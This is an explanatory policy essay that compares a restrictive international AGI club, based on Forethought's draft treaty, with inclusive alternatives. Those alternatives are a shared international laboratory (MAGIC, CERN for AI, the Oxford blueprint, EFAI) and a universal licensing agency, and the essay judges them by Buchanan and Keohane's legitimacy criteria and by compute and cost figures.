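# Inclusive international AI regimes as the alternative to a restrictive club

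## What a club is compared with, and why it matters

An inclusive international AI regime governs frontier AI, lets any state join on equal terms, and gives members outside the leading powers a real say. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, which take very large amounts of computing power to train. The regime could be a shared international laboratory that many states own and oversee, replacing separate national or company projects. It could also be a universal licensing agency that sets common rules and permits, inspects or certifies development in every country. Neither institution exists. The competing proposal is a restrictive club, in which a few states may develop frontier AI and keep other states from doing so.

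A club takes something from the states outside it, and its defenders justify this by comparing the club with a baseline, meaning what would happen without it. The baseline could be an uncoordinated race between companies and governments, or it could be an inclusive regime. A club may seem better than the race but worse than the inclusive regime, so much of the argument about clubs is about which baseline to use.

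### Who develops frontier AI in late 2026

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China instead has dozens of companies producing competitive models, from Alibaba and ByteDance to the food-delivery firm Meituan, which entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models.

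The gap between American and Chinese AI is hard to measure. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot overtook Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a widely watched public ranking. That September, a specialist at Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

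Computing power is more unevenly spread across countries than model quality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A single developer can also need a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A few other places have influence because they supply the industry. Taiwan, for example, is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

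Most states do not train frontier models today, so by promising not to, they would give up only the option of doing so later and whatever bargaining strength comes with it. China, however, would have to halt a large industry.

### What a restrictive club permits, forbids and offers

*An international project to develop AGI*, a note by the research organisation Forethought, sets out one such arrangement in a plain-English draft treaty. The treaty would create a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The draft is still useful because it specifies who gets what, which most proposals on this scale never do.

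The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft sets the threshold at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, about twice Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, a large American model released in July 2025. Anyone who wanted to exceed it would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the new model could not automate much of AI research.

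| Position under the draft treaty | Say in decisions | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% of votes | A profit share, the right to buy frontier chips, half of the project's computing capacity on its soil |
| The eight other founding members | 15% of votes between them | A profit share, the right to buy frontier chips, the other half of the computing capacity |
| Members that join later | Up to 23% of votes between them, which they have to buy | A profit share, the right to buy frontier chips |
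| Non-members in good standing | No influence over decisions | A fraction of profits, paid access to models that the project opens up, promises about sovereignty and a fair share of newly valuable resources |
| All other states | No influence over decisions | No AI-related trade with the members |

A non-member stays in good standing by not training above the line without permission and by not attacking members. In return it gets benefits and assurances, including the members' promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. The weakness of this bargain is that the members also decide, by a two-thirds vote, whether a non-member is still in good standing. A state that has given up its own AI development would depend on that judgement for everything in the fourth row of the table.

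### The comparative-benefit condition

Whether a club has the right to impose such terms is a question of legitimacy. The most suitable standard comes from *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, so applying its standard to AI extends it. Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to penalize breaking them or reward keeping them. An institution can have that right without being fully just. If people withheld support from every institution that fell short of justice, they would lose the institutions through which justice might advance.

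Nor does exclusion alone make an institution illegitimate on this account. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that every state must consent, because that would hand a veto to tyrannies. They do presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and a club that bound large democracies against their will would have trouble with that presumption. But an objection to the club on behalf of an inclusive regime has to run mainly through another of their criteria, comparative benefit. An institution's legitimacy comes into question if a rival institution

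- would bring significantly greater benefits,
- is feasible,
- is accessible without excessive transition costs, and
- is minimally acceptable morally.

All four have to be true of the same alternative, so a critic of the club cannot combine the benefits of an ambitious design with the feasibility of a modest one.

The word "significantly" protects existing institutions from being overturned for small gains. Buchanan and Keohane regard stability as a virtue and warn against confusing legitimacy with the best possible efficiency. An institution that refuses to improve when it easily could is a different case, because its refusal suggests that its leaders are incompetent or never meant to deliver. The benefits that count are mainly those the institution invokes to justify its existence. For an AI club, these would include slower, more careful development and better protection of model weights,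 so an inclusive regime has to do well on safety too. Fairness alone is not enough under this condition, because Buchanan and Keohane treat the complaint that rich members take an unjustifiably large share of the benefits as a separate dispute, in which people disagree about which standard to apply.

They explain feasibility least, giving no definition or threshold of probability, and how likely success must be for something to count as feasible is disputed. Their treatment of global democracy gives some idea of what fails, and it shows that being possible in principle is not enough. They set global democracy aside as a standard because no global political structure or worldwide public exists to support it, and because they see no reason to expect the necessary conditions in the foreseeable future.

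Transition costs are the losses, delays and risks of moving from the present arrangement to another. They may be too high to justify a switch even to a rival that would work once in place. For AI, the obvious ones are the delay from negotiations, during which companies go on training new models, and the risk of a gap after the old safeguards lapse and before the new ones work. Transition costs depend heavily on when the comparison is made. Before a club exists, its founders also have to negotiate a treaty, build data centres and recruit staff, so the only additional costs of an inclusive regime are those of its wider membership. Once the club is running, all the costs of replacing it count against the rival. Under this condition, a club that starts first therefore has an advantage unrelated to its merits.

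The moral requirement is deliberately low. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which Buchanan and Keohane take to include physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations. Because the test concerns the institution's own conduct, a regime open to all states would not fail it merely by admitting governments that abuse their own citizens. Admitting them may, however, reduce the regime's benefits. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was discredited because its members included notorious abusers, among them Libya, which chaired it in 2003.

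Comparative benefit and the other criteria are presumptions. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. In extraordinary circumstances, an institution could fail one or two and still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane describe such a case, in which there is no feasible and accessible alternative, having no institution would be sufficiently grim, and there is reason to believe the institution has the resources and political will to correct its fault.

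Defenders of a club could use this allowance to argue that a lopsided club may be the best available option if an inclusive regime is out of reach and an AI race would be dangerous. But the allowance also requires a will to correct the imbalance, which is a demanding condition and easier to overlook. Forethought's draft treaty allows for some correction, since it is labelled interim and definitive terms are due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. However, amendments need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States, which gains most from the imbalance, would hold 52%, enough to block any attempt to remove it.

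### How the baseline changes the verdict

A club has large advantages over a race in which several companies and governments are trying to build AGI and none dares to slow down. Forethought expects three main gains from giving one project a monopoly: the developer can slow or pause at dangerous moments, favour less hazardous uses of AI, and more easily protect the model weights. A state outside the club might well accept its own exclusion in return for these gains.

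The case for the club is weaker when the alternative is an inclusive regime rather than a race. A shared international laboratory that was the world's only frontier developer could, like the club, pause at dangerous moments and favour safer uses. Those two gains come from having a single developer, whoever controls it, so neither is a reason to prefer the club. The club may still protect the model weights better, if fewer members mean fewer leaks. But states that share in an inclusive regime's decisions have less reason to steal the technology or build a rival to it. Forethought accepts this reasoning, and wants outsiders to benefit from its project partly to discourage theft and racing. If the inclusive regime is much better than the club and meets the other three parts of the condition, the club's legitimacy is in doubt. If the regime isn't feasible, the club is again the better choice.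 Two people can therefore agree on exactly how the club would work and still disagree about whether it is justified, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

So showing that a club is better than a race is not enough to justify it. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about institutions in general. They think an institution should do more than make everyone better off than they would be without one. Several possible institutions usually pass that easy test, and parties with different interests will prefer different ones. Forethought likewise writes that the desirability of its project "depends on what the realistic alternatives are", and names three: a project of the US government alone, private development under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. Only the UN project resembles an inclusive regime. Forethought tentatively prefers its own design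 to all three, though it worries that an international project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

States deciding whether to join also compare the club with an alternative, and the club can influence that comparison. Forethought argues that other countries would want to join because a purely American project would shut them out of control over AGI, and at worst leave them powerless. That is a good reason to prefer membership to an American monopoly, but it doesn't settle whether membership is better than a regime with equal terms. The club can also make staying out worse, as when members refuse all AI-related trade with states that do not comply. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that a weak democracy's participation in the WTO is hardly voluntary, because staying out would seriously harm it. A long list of signatories would be poor evidence that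 a club is legitimate if the club had itself made refusal harmful.

### Membership, votes and access

"Inclusive" can refer to who may join an arrangement, who can vote in it, or who gets access to the models and their benefits. People who argue about inclusion often use the term in different senses, and an arrangement can be open in one sense and closed in another.

A project can be open to every country while a few members control it. Forethought's draft invites all countries to join, including China, although existing members could reject an applicant by a two-thirds vote. The United States would decide ordinary matters alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, it would need partners to reach the required two-thirds of votes. It and the other founding members would together hold 67%, just enough to pass a decision even if every later member voted against it. Open membership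 of this kind does not make the project an inclusive regime, because most of the countries that joined would have no real say.

Even formally equal votes can give a country little influence. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by the political scientist Richard Steinberg on the Uruguay Round, the 1986 to 1994 trade negotiations that led to the WTO. The negotiators worked by consensus, which formally allowed any country to object, but poor countries' consent to the new rules was merely nominal because their alternatives were so unattractive. Other organisations give their members unequal votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how this worked in the original Intelsat, the satellite organisation after which Forethought names its project. Voting rights there depended on how much each member used the system, so a country that used the satellites little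 still received the service but had a small vote.

A state can have access to AI without membership or a vote. Moonshot announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, so that companies and governments could adapt the model and run it on their own systems. A government that does so gains no membership and no influence over what Moonshot builds next or how carefully the company tests it. Holding the weights is also a stronger form of access than the paid access in Forethought's draft. A state with the weights can keep using the model whatever the developer later decides, whereas paid access lasts only as long as the members consider the state to be in good standing.

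A club can share profits and sell access to its models without giving up any control. The more it shares, the harder it is for an inclusive regime to offer significantly greater benefits of that kind. The inclusive regime's advantage then has to come from the influence that votes give over which risks the developer takes and when it stops.

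## The case for a shared international laboratory

The case for one laboratory that many states own starts from the race between developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the common worry that companies will sacrifice safety to be the first to release a better product.

A single international laboratory would have no rivals. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for new research. No company could follow that rule while its competitors kept training. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, add that such a laboratory could study how to control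 powerful systems without joining a race.

Joint ownership is meant to give the members a common interest in safety. When one country runs its own project, it gains a lead by taking risks, while other countries share only the danger. The owners of a shared laboratory would all receive its results, so none could get ahead of the others by taking risks, and all would suffer from an accident. This removes one motive for haste, the fear that another owner will get ahead, though the members might still agree to hurry for the sake of new medicines or economic growth.

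The laboratory would also share what it produced, and doing so would be cheap. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it. Once the owners have paid for training, serving another country adds only running costs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific, such as extensions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They see these benefits as a reason for states to join and to enforce the ban on development elsewhere, since the ban works better the more states take part.

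### Three designs

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sets out a European design. It takes up a proposal by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for an institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Abecassis and colleagues, several of them at the University of Oxford, propose a partnership of what they call AI bridge powers, countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. This definition excludes the United States and China.

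| | MAGIC (2023) | CERN for AI (2025) | Oxford blueprint (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Global | Regional, with a few partners | Partial, without the US and China |
| Membership | Any state that signs the treaty | At first the EU and its close neighbours, the UK, Switzerland and Canada; later entrants in two tiers | Bridge powers, with looser roles for research partners |
| Votes | No rule proposed | Partly weighted by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | Left to the founders |
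| Access | Benefits for all signatories, sensitive research only for vetted staff | The most sensitive models for full members only | Could depend on what each member contributes |
| Development elsewhere | Illegal above a computing threshold | Continues | Continues |

Only MAGIC invites every state, but it is not clearly an inclusive regime. Hausenloy and colleagues want "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research", so a state could give up its own AI development without seeing what the laboratory was building. MAGIC also has no voting rule, so it is unclear whether that state would have a real say. The two later designs give their members more definite influence, partly because the strongest AI powers are absent, but they are less open. In CERN for AI, decisions about expansion could need a supermajority of the founders as well as of the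 full membership, which would let the founders block an expansion that most members wanted.

**Funding.** Governments would pay for most of the laboratory. Petropoulos and colleagues budget €30–35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Under their plan, the EU and member states would provide the core funding, companies would add to it, and the laboratory could earn income by licensing models and renting out spare computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues would let members contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and members' licensing rights could scale with their contributions. Hausenloy and colleagues propose collective support but give no formula for dividing the cost.

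**Sites.** MAGIC would occupy one highly secure site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. CERN for AI would keep sensitive work at a central facility and spread other research and computing hubs across its members, so that more countries benefit from what they pay in. The Oxford blueprint would also have a few core facilities, because researchers need enough colleagues around them, and would link data centres across borders. It acknowledges that concentrated computing power still performs slightly better.

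In CERN for AI, the member states' representatives would appoint an executive director, who would choose the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations. Programme directors would defend their plans during a three-month trial, then run their programmes with considerable freedom for five to seven years. MAGIC would select researchers for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and balance nationalities where possible.

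Petropoulos and colleagues give the most detail on how the laboratory would make decisions about training and release. In their proposal, a board with one representative per state would have to approve major increases in scale and major releases, after advice from independent experts. The laboratory would publish its models openly at first. As the models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to vetted firms instead. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models only through its own service. MAGIC would release a result only after checking that it posed no safety risk. The Oxford blueprint leaves the choice between licensing, central deployment and open release to the founding members.

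**Development outside MAGIC.** Signatories to MAGIC would require cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a threshold, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also deny AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Staying out would therefore put a state at a disadvantage, much as it would under Forethought's draft treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's. Training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the 10²⁴ limit. The ban would have held back the next generation of models in 2023, but would now stop every leading developer from training a successor to its current ones. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect to lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

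The differences over outside development matter most for the comparison with a club. MAGIC offers the larger benefit, an end to the race, but Buchanan and Keohane's condition also requires feasibility, and the MAGIC paper leaves political feasibility aside. It suggests only that the United States and a small group of other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. The two designs from 2025 need no agreement from Washington or Beijing, which makes them far easier to start. But each would add another competitor to the race, and its members would have no vote on what American or Chinese companies do. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to strengthen its members' bargaining position in later negotiations over global rules, so their laboratory is better understood as a possible step towards an inclusive regime.

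### How far CERN is a precedent

CERN shows that states can own an expensive scientific facility together for decades. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote in the governing council. Abecassis and colleagues borrow the proportional payments, while Petropoulos and colleagues borrow the division into full members, associate members and observers. However, CERN for AI would weight votes partly by investment, which would give rich members more formal power than they have at CERN.

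The two fields also differ in how their results can be used. CERN's founding convention, signed in 1953, bars work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. Members could easily accept this openness because none of them could turn a newly discovered particle into a weapon or a product. Openness also brought unexpected benefits, above all the World Wide Web, which began at CERN in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information.

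Frontier AI has military and commercial uses from the start. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, and Hausenloy and colleagues would vet MAGIC's research before sharing it even with scientists from member states. A laboratory that published everything would give its methods to its competitors. CERN therefore offers little guidance on who should see a shared AI laboratory's results and who should profit from them, which are likely to be among the hardest questions to negotiate.

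Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that multinational frontier AI development has no direct precedent. They also cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which is a closer commercial match. Several governments backed it because none of their national industries could compete alone with the American manufacturers. Airbus succeeded as a competitor and left those manufacturers in business, so it supports the Oxford blueprint much better than it supports MAGIC.

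CERN has no military purpose, but international conflict still affected it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the member states decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, although CERN kept a separate agreement with an international research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Russia had never been a full member, and CERN's experiments continued.

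A partial AI laboratory could probably survive a similar break. A laboratory with a worldwide monopoly would be more vulnerable, because a large state that left or was expelled would take trained researchers home and lose its main reason to respect the ban. Petropoulos and colleagues would allow CERN for AI to suspend or expel members that passed on technology without permission. Expulsion would protect future research, but not what the member had already learned.

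### What it costs to reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues estimate how quickly the price of competing is rising. They start with $480 million for training Grok 4 in 2025 and multiply by 2.4 each year, the growth rate for the most compute-intensive models between 2016 and 2024. For the cluster of chips that a leading developer needs, they start with the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 and multiply by 1.9 each year.

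| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A leading company's annual budget may be higher than these figures, because it may train several large models and build several clusters in a year, and the training figures leave out salaries. The training figures may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times their own figure for that year.

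Seven European countries have now begun a shared laboratory on a far smaller budget. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the non-profit laboratory will start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, which calls the laboratory the European Future AI Lab.

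Leading companies spend far more. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, or about $220 million a day, as Petropoulos and colleagues note. EFAI's private partners have promised €160 million a year, which is less than Microsoft planned to spend in a day. Much of Microsoft's spending goes toward serving customers, so a research laboratory would need less. But even AMD, one of EFAI's partners, bet $8.2 billion on a single venture in virtual worlds in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026).

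Computing power gives a closer comparison. EFAI's allowance of a hundred million GPU hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is roughly 150 times that number, if EFAI's chips perform about as well as Nvidia's H100. If they were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a year's allowance would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a third of what it took to train Grok 4.

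EFAI's founders describe research "beyond large language models" that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for university laboratories. They don't promise to win by scale, but a new method could make the gap in computing power less important. For now, EFAI is evidence that a group of European governments will share a laboratory. Its starting budget is about 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought their version would need, so it is little evidence of whether those governments would pay for a laboratory at the frontier.

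The Oxford blueprint relies on Europe having much more computing power soon. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five "gigafactories", very large computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. That date looks optimistic, because the EU opened bidding only in July 2026, for up to seven centres costing €30 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that about €1 billion was committed at that point and that the chips were still American. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the partnership, which is meant to reduce dependence on the United States, would at first depend on it for hardware.

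One of their replies on cost is that a lab can come close to the frontier without spending as much as its leaders, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did. Moonshot's success in July 2026 supports this reply, because China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. But Europe and its partners would start with less. By the blueprint's own figures for October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had about a third as much AI computing power as China.

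Another reply is that the partnership might be able to recruit leading researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes those who have already left for American companies, so it shows how many the partnership might recruit if it could offer attractive salaries and enough computing power. Abecassis and colleagues add that the investment would be worthwhile even if the laboratory fell short, because it would produce better data, infrastructure and expertise. But they concede that only models close to the frontier would end members' dependence on foreign ones.

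Petropoulos and colleagues compare their budget of €30–35 billion over three years with an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that Europe needs €34–114 billion of public money every year to become competitive in advanced digital technology. Their budget would be a modest part of that total. Whether governments can afford it depends on what they would otherwise fund.

As a global monopoly, MAGIC would have no competitors to outspend, so it could choose its own pace and budget. The larger cost would fall on the companies and investors whose plans it cancelled. Abecassis and colleagues put expected American spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion for 2025. The MAGIC proposal does not include compensation for these companies and investors.

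### Slowness and concentrated power

International projects tend to be slow, and AI is moving quickly. Von der Leyen backed a CERN for AI in July 2024. If EFAI opens on time, it will have taken almost three years from then to open even a small laboratory with seven founding states, all in the EU. When the founders announced EFAI, its legal body still needed approval, which the Commission promised to speed up.

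Both 2025 designs would keep politicians out of daily management to prevent delay. Petropoulos and colleagues follow the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets strategy and a director general runs operations. They also propose that members agree in advance which AI capabilities would trigger extra checks, so that they wouldn't have to redesign the institution in a crisis. Abecassis and colleagues also want to avoid long consensus procedures, and accept that a laboratory modelled on earlier projects such as CERN would need significant changes to move fast enough. These measures could speed up a laboratory once it exists, but they do much less to shorten the earlier negotiations over money, sites and votes.

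Slow research is less of a problem for MAGIC, which exists partly to slow development down. The time before the ban takes effect matters more, because companies may hurry to finish models before then.

Concentrated power is a more serious objection to MAGIC than to the partial laboratories, which would still have competitors. Under MAGIC's monopoly, no outside developer could expose its mistakes or offer an alternative if its owners misused it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralisation could also hold back safety research, since many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress. They therefore propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make security harder.

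The general reply is that a laboratory owned by many states is safer than one owned by a single state. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology from everyone else, because they would have to agree to do so. Their disagreements could also make it harder for one government to use the laboratory against its rivals. This protection weakens if a few large contributors hold most of the votes, or if the members share an interest that conflicts with those of non-member states.

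Petropoulos and colleagues add protection for whistleblowers, partly public audits and two independent boards of experts. But the experts would mostly advise, and the board of member states would have no formal external oversight. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a stronger check for a hypothetical project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give this board its authority, but a similar board in an international laboratory would have to get it from the founding treaty, and the governments that had paid for the laboratory would have to let experts overrule them.

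## The case for a universal licensing agency

A licensing agency would leave frontier development with the companies and states that already do it, and hold all of them to the same rules. It would let any developer that met a common standard train a frontier model and refuse any that did not, even if it were one of the American or Chinese companies now in the lead. No state would have to give up its own AI development, whereas a restrictive club requires most states to do so and MAGIC requires all of them to.

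*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that national regulation can stop companies in one country from undercutting each other on safety, but governments may then weaken their own rules to keep up with other countries. A common minimum standard removes that reason to weaken them. Companies that met the standard would still race each other, so a licensing agency would offer less protection than a monopoly laboratory that could stop whenever it saw danger. But the agency would avoid the concentration of power that a monopoly brings.

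An agency could also slow everyone down together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, two of which require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and prohibit runs above 10²⁷. The prohibition would apply to both leaders and latecomers.

### Why it may be easier to set up than a laboratory

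Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would not require governments to raise tens of billions of euros, choose a site or merge competing companies. It would work through national regulators, as several existing bodies do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and other countries can refuse flights from those that do it badly. The International Maritime Organization plays a similar role in shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in combating money laundering.

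These bodies have a fairly good record of changing national rules. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. Such bodies can also start quickly. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. However, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests were closer in aviation than they are in AI. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit, but three years later it does not exist.

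The plan also presumed that the leading AI states would soon be licensing developers at home, but national regulation is weaker than expected. The EU does impose extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. However, the United States revoked its federal order on reporting large training runs in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governments regulate similar subjects but disagree about which models their rules cover. Only the EU and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold. The IAIO could tolerate many differences between national laws, but regulators would need to agree on when a developer has to apply for a license.

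### A licence from application to penalty

A company planning a training run as large as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would have to apply for a license because of the run's size. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, while Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from 10²⁶ and expects the figure to rise. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but regulators can know it before training, when a model's abilities are often still unclear.

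Under the IAIO's standards, the company itself and the data centre would also need licences. The company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip it bought, protect the models on its machines and turn away unlicensed customers.

Before training, the company submits a description of its methods, data and hardware. Belfield would eventually also require a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear power plant operators must provide. It would cover the model's expected abilities, its protection against theft and the company's plans for testing. Trager and colleagues would let either the company or a third party evaluate the model. Belfield prefers independent assessors, including the AI safety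 institutes that several governments have set up, and would have them test the model during and after training.

Under both proposals, the national regulator grants the licence, not the international body. In Belfield's fullest version, the regulator decides twice, first whether the company may begin training and later whether it may release the model.

While the model trains, the data centre reports how customers use its chips. The regulator can send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared run. If the company breaks the rules, the regulator can halt the run, impose penalties or withdraw a licence. If the regulator fails to act, the whole country may lose access to advanced chips or to foreign markets.

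The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which leaves a large gap: systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take longer and hope that civilian rules will make it easier to achieve. Until then, a government could avoid licensing by putting a project under its defence ministry, and the leading powers are best placed to do that.

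### Certifying regulators or inspecting developers

The IAIO would certify countries, and each government would regulate its own companies. To certify a country, the IAIO would check that it had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. International sanctions usually fail because each government waits for others to act, but under this system a government would have to change the rules to avoid acting. But if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow.

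This design also helps keep technical secrets within each country. International inspectors inside a leading company could learn its training methods and pass them to rivals, so national regulators would deal with the company and tell the IAIO only what it needed for certification. Some secrets could still leak, because the people who write the standards need to understand the latest techniques. A state might then recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, which would protect the secret but make the standard harder to defend.

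Belfield's International AI Agency follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities itself. It would set safety standards, monitor and inspect developers, and help more countries to use AI. Belfield describes how it could grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods through an international network.
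3. Governments turn the agreed methods into common standards at AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies publish with what the standards require, and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, where they check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

Belfield leaves inspections until last because states resist them. The IAEA agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s, by Belfield's count thirteen years after it was founded.

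The Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its force, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does for the IAEA. Members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Next, they would hold owners responsible for missing chips and audit suppliers at random. Later chips would carry hardware that could confirm their location or stop them working without permission. Finally, members would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not meet the agency's standards.

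Belfield thinks a universal licensing agency would work because few companies can make AI chips and nobody can usefully stockpile them. Many production steps depend on one to three companies, while each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips age quickly, so a country that lost its supply would soon fall behind.

| | Belfield's agency | Trager and colleagues' IAIO |
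|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Companies and data centres | National laws and regulators |
| Who sees developers' methods | National regulators and possibly international inspectors | Mainly national regulators |
| Sanction | No advanced chips | No trade in AI products, and possibly no chips |
| Likely members | The US and its allies, probably without China | Any country that meets the standard |

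The last row shows a serious limit of Belfield's version. Belfield would like every major AI power in the agency, but does not expect China to join because of rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger at chip controls and fears of espionage. An agency without China could not license the Chinese companies that now build competitive models. It would also fit with Belfield's separate proposal for a US-led partnership to develop frontier AI, which is much closer to a club.

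### Equal rules and unequal means

The right to apply is of little immediate use to a country if none of its companies can afford a frontier training run. Ansari cites research that places many countries in a "Compute South", which has less power to shape AI, or a "Compute Desert", which has little prospect of influencing AI by controlling computing power.

Under a universal licensing agency, a country that cannot apply today could still apply later if costs fell or if it pooled money with other countries, as the Oxford blueprint suggests. Under a club, it would already have signed away that option. The agency would also benefit the country in the meantime by regulating foreign models that could harm its citizens.

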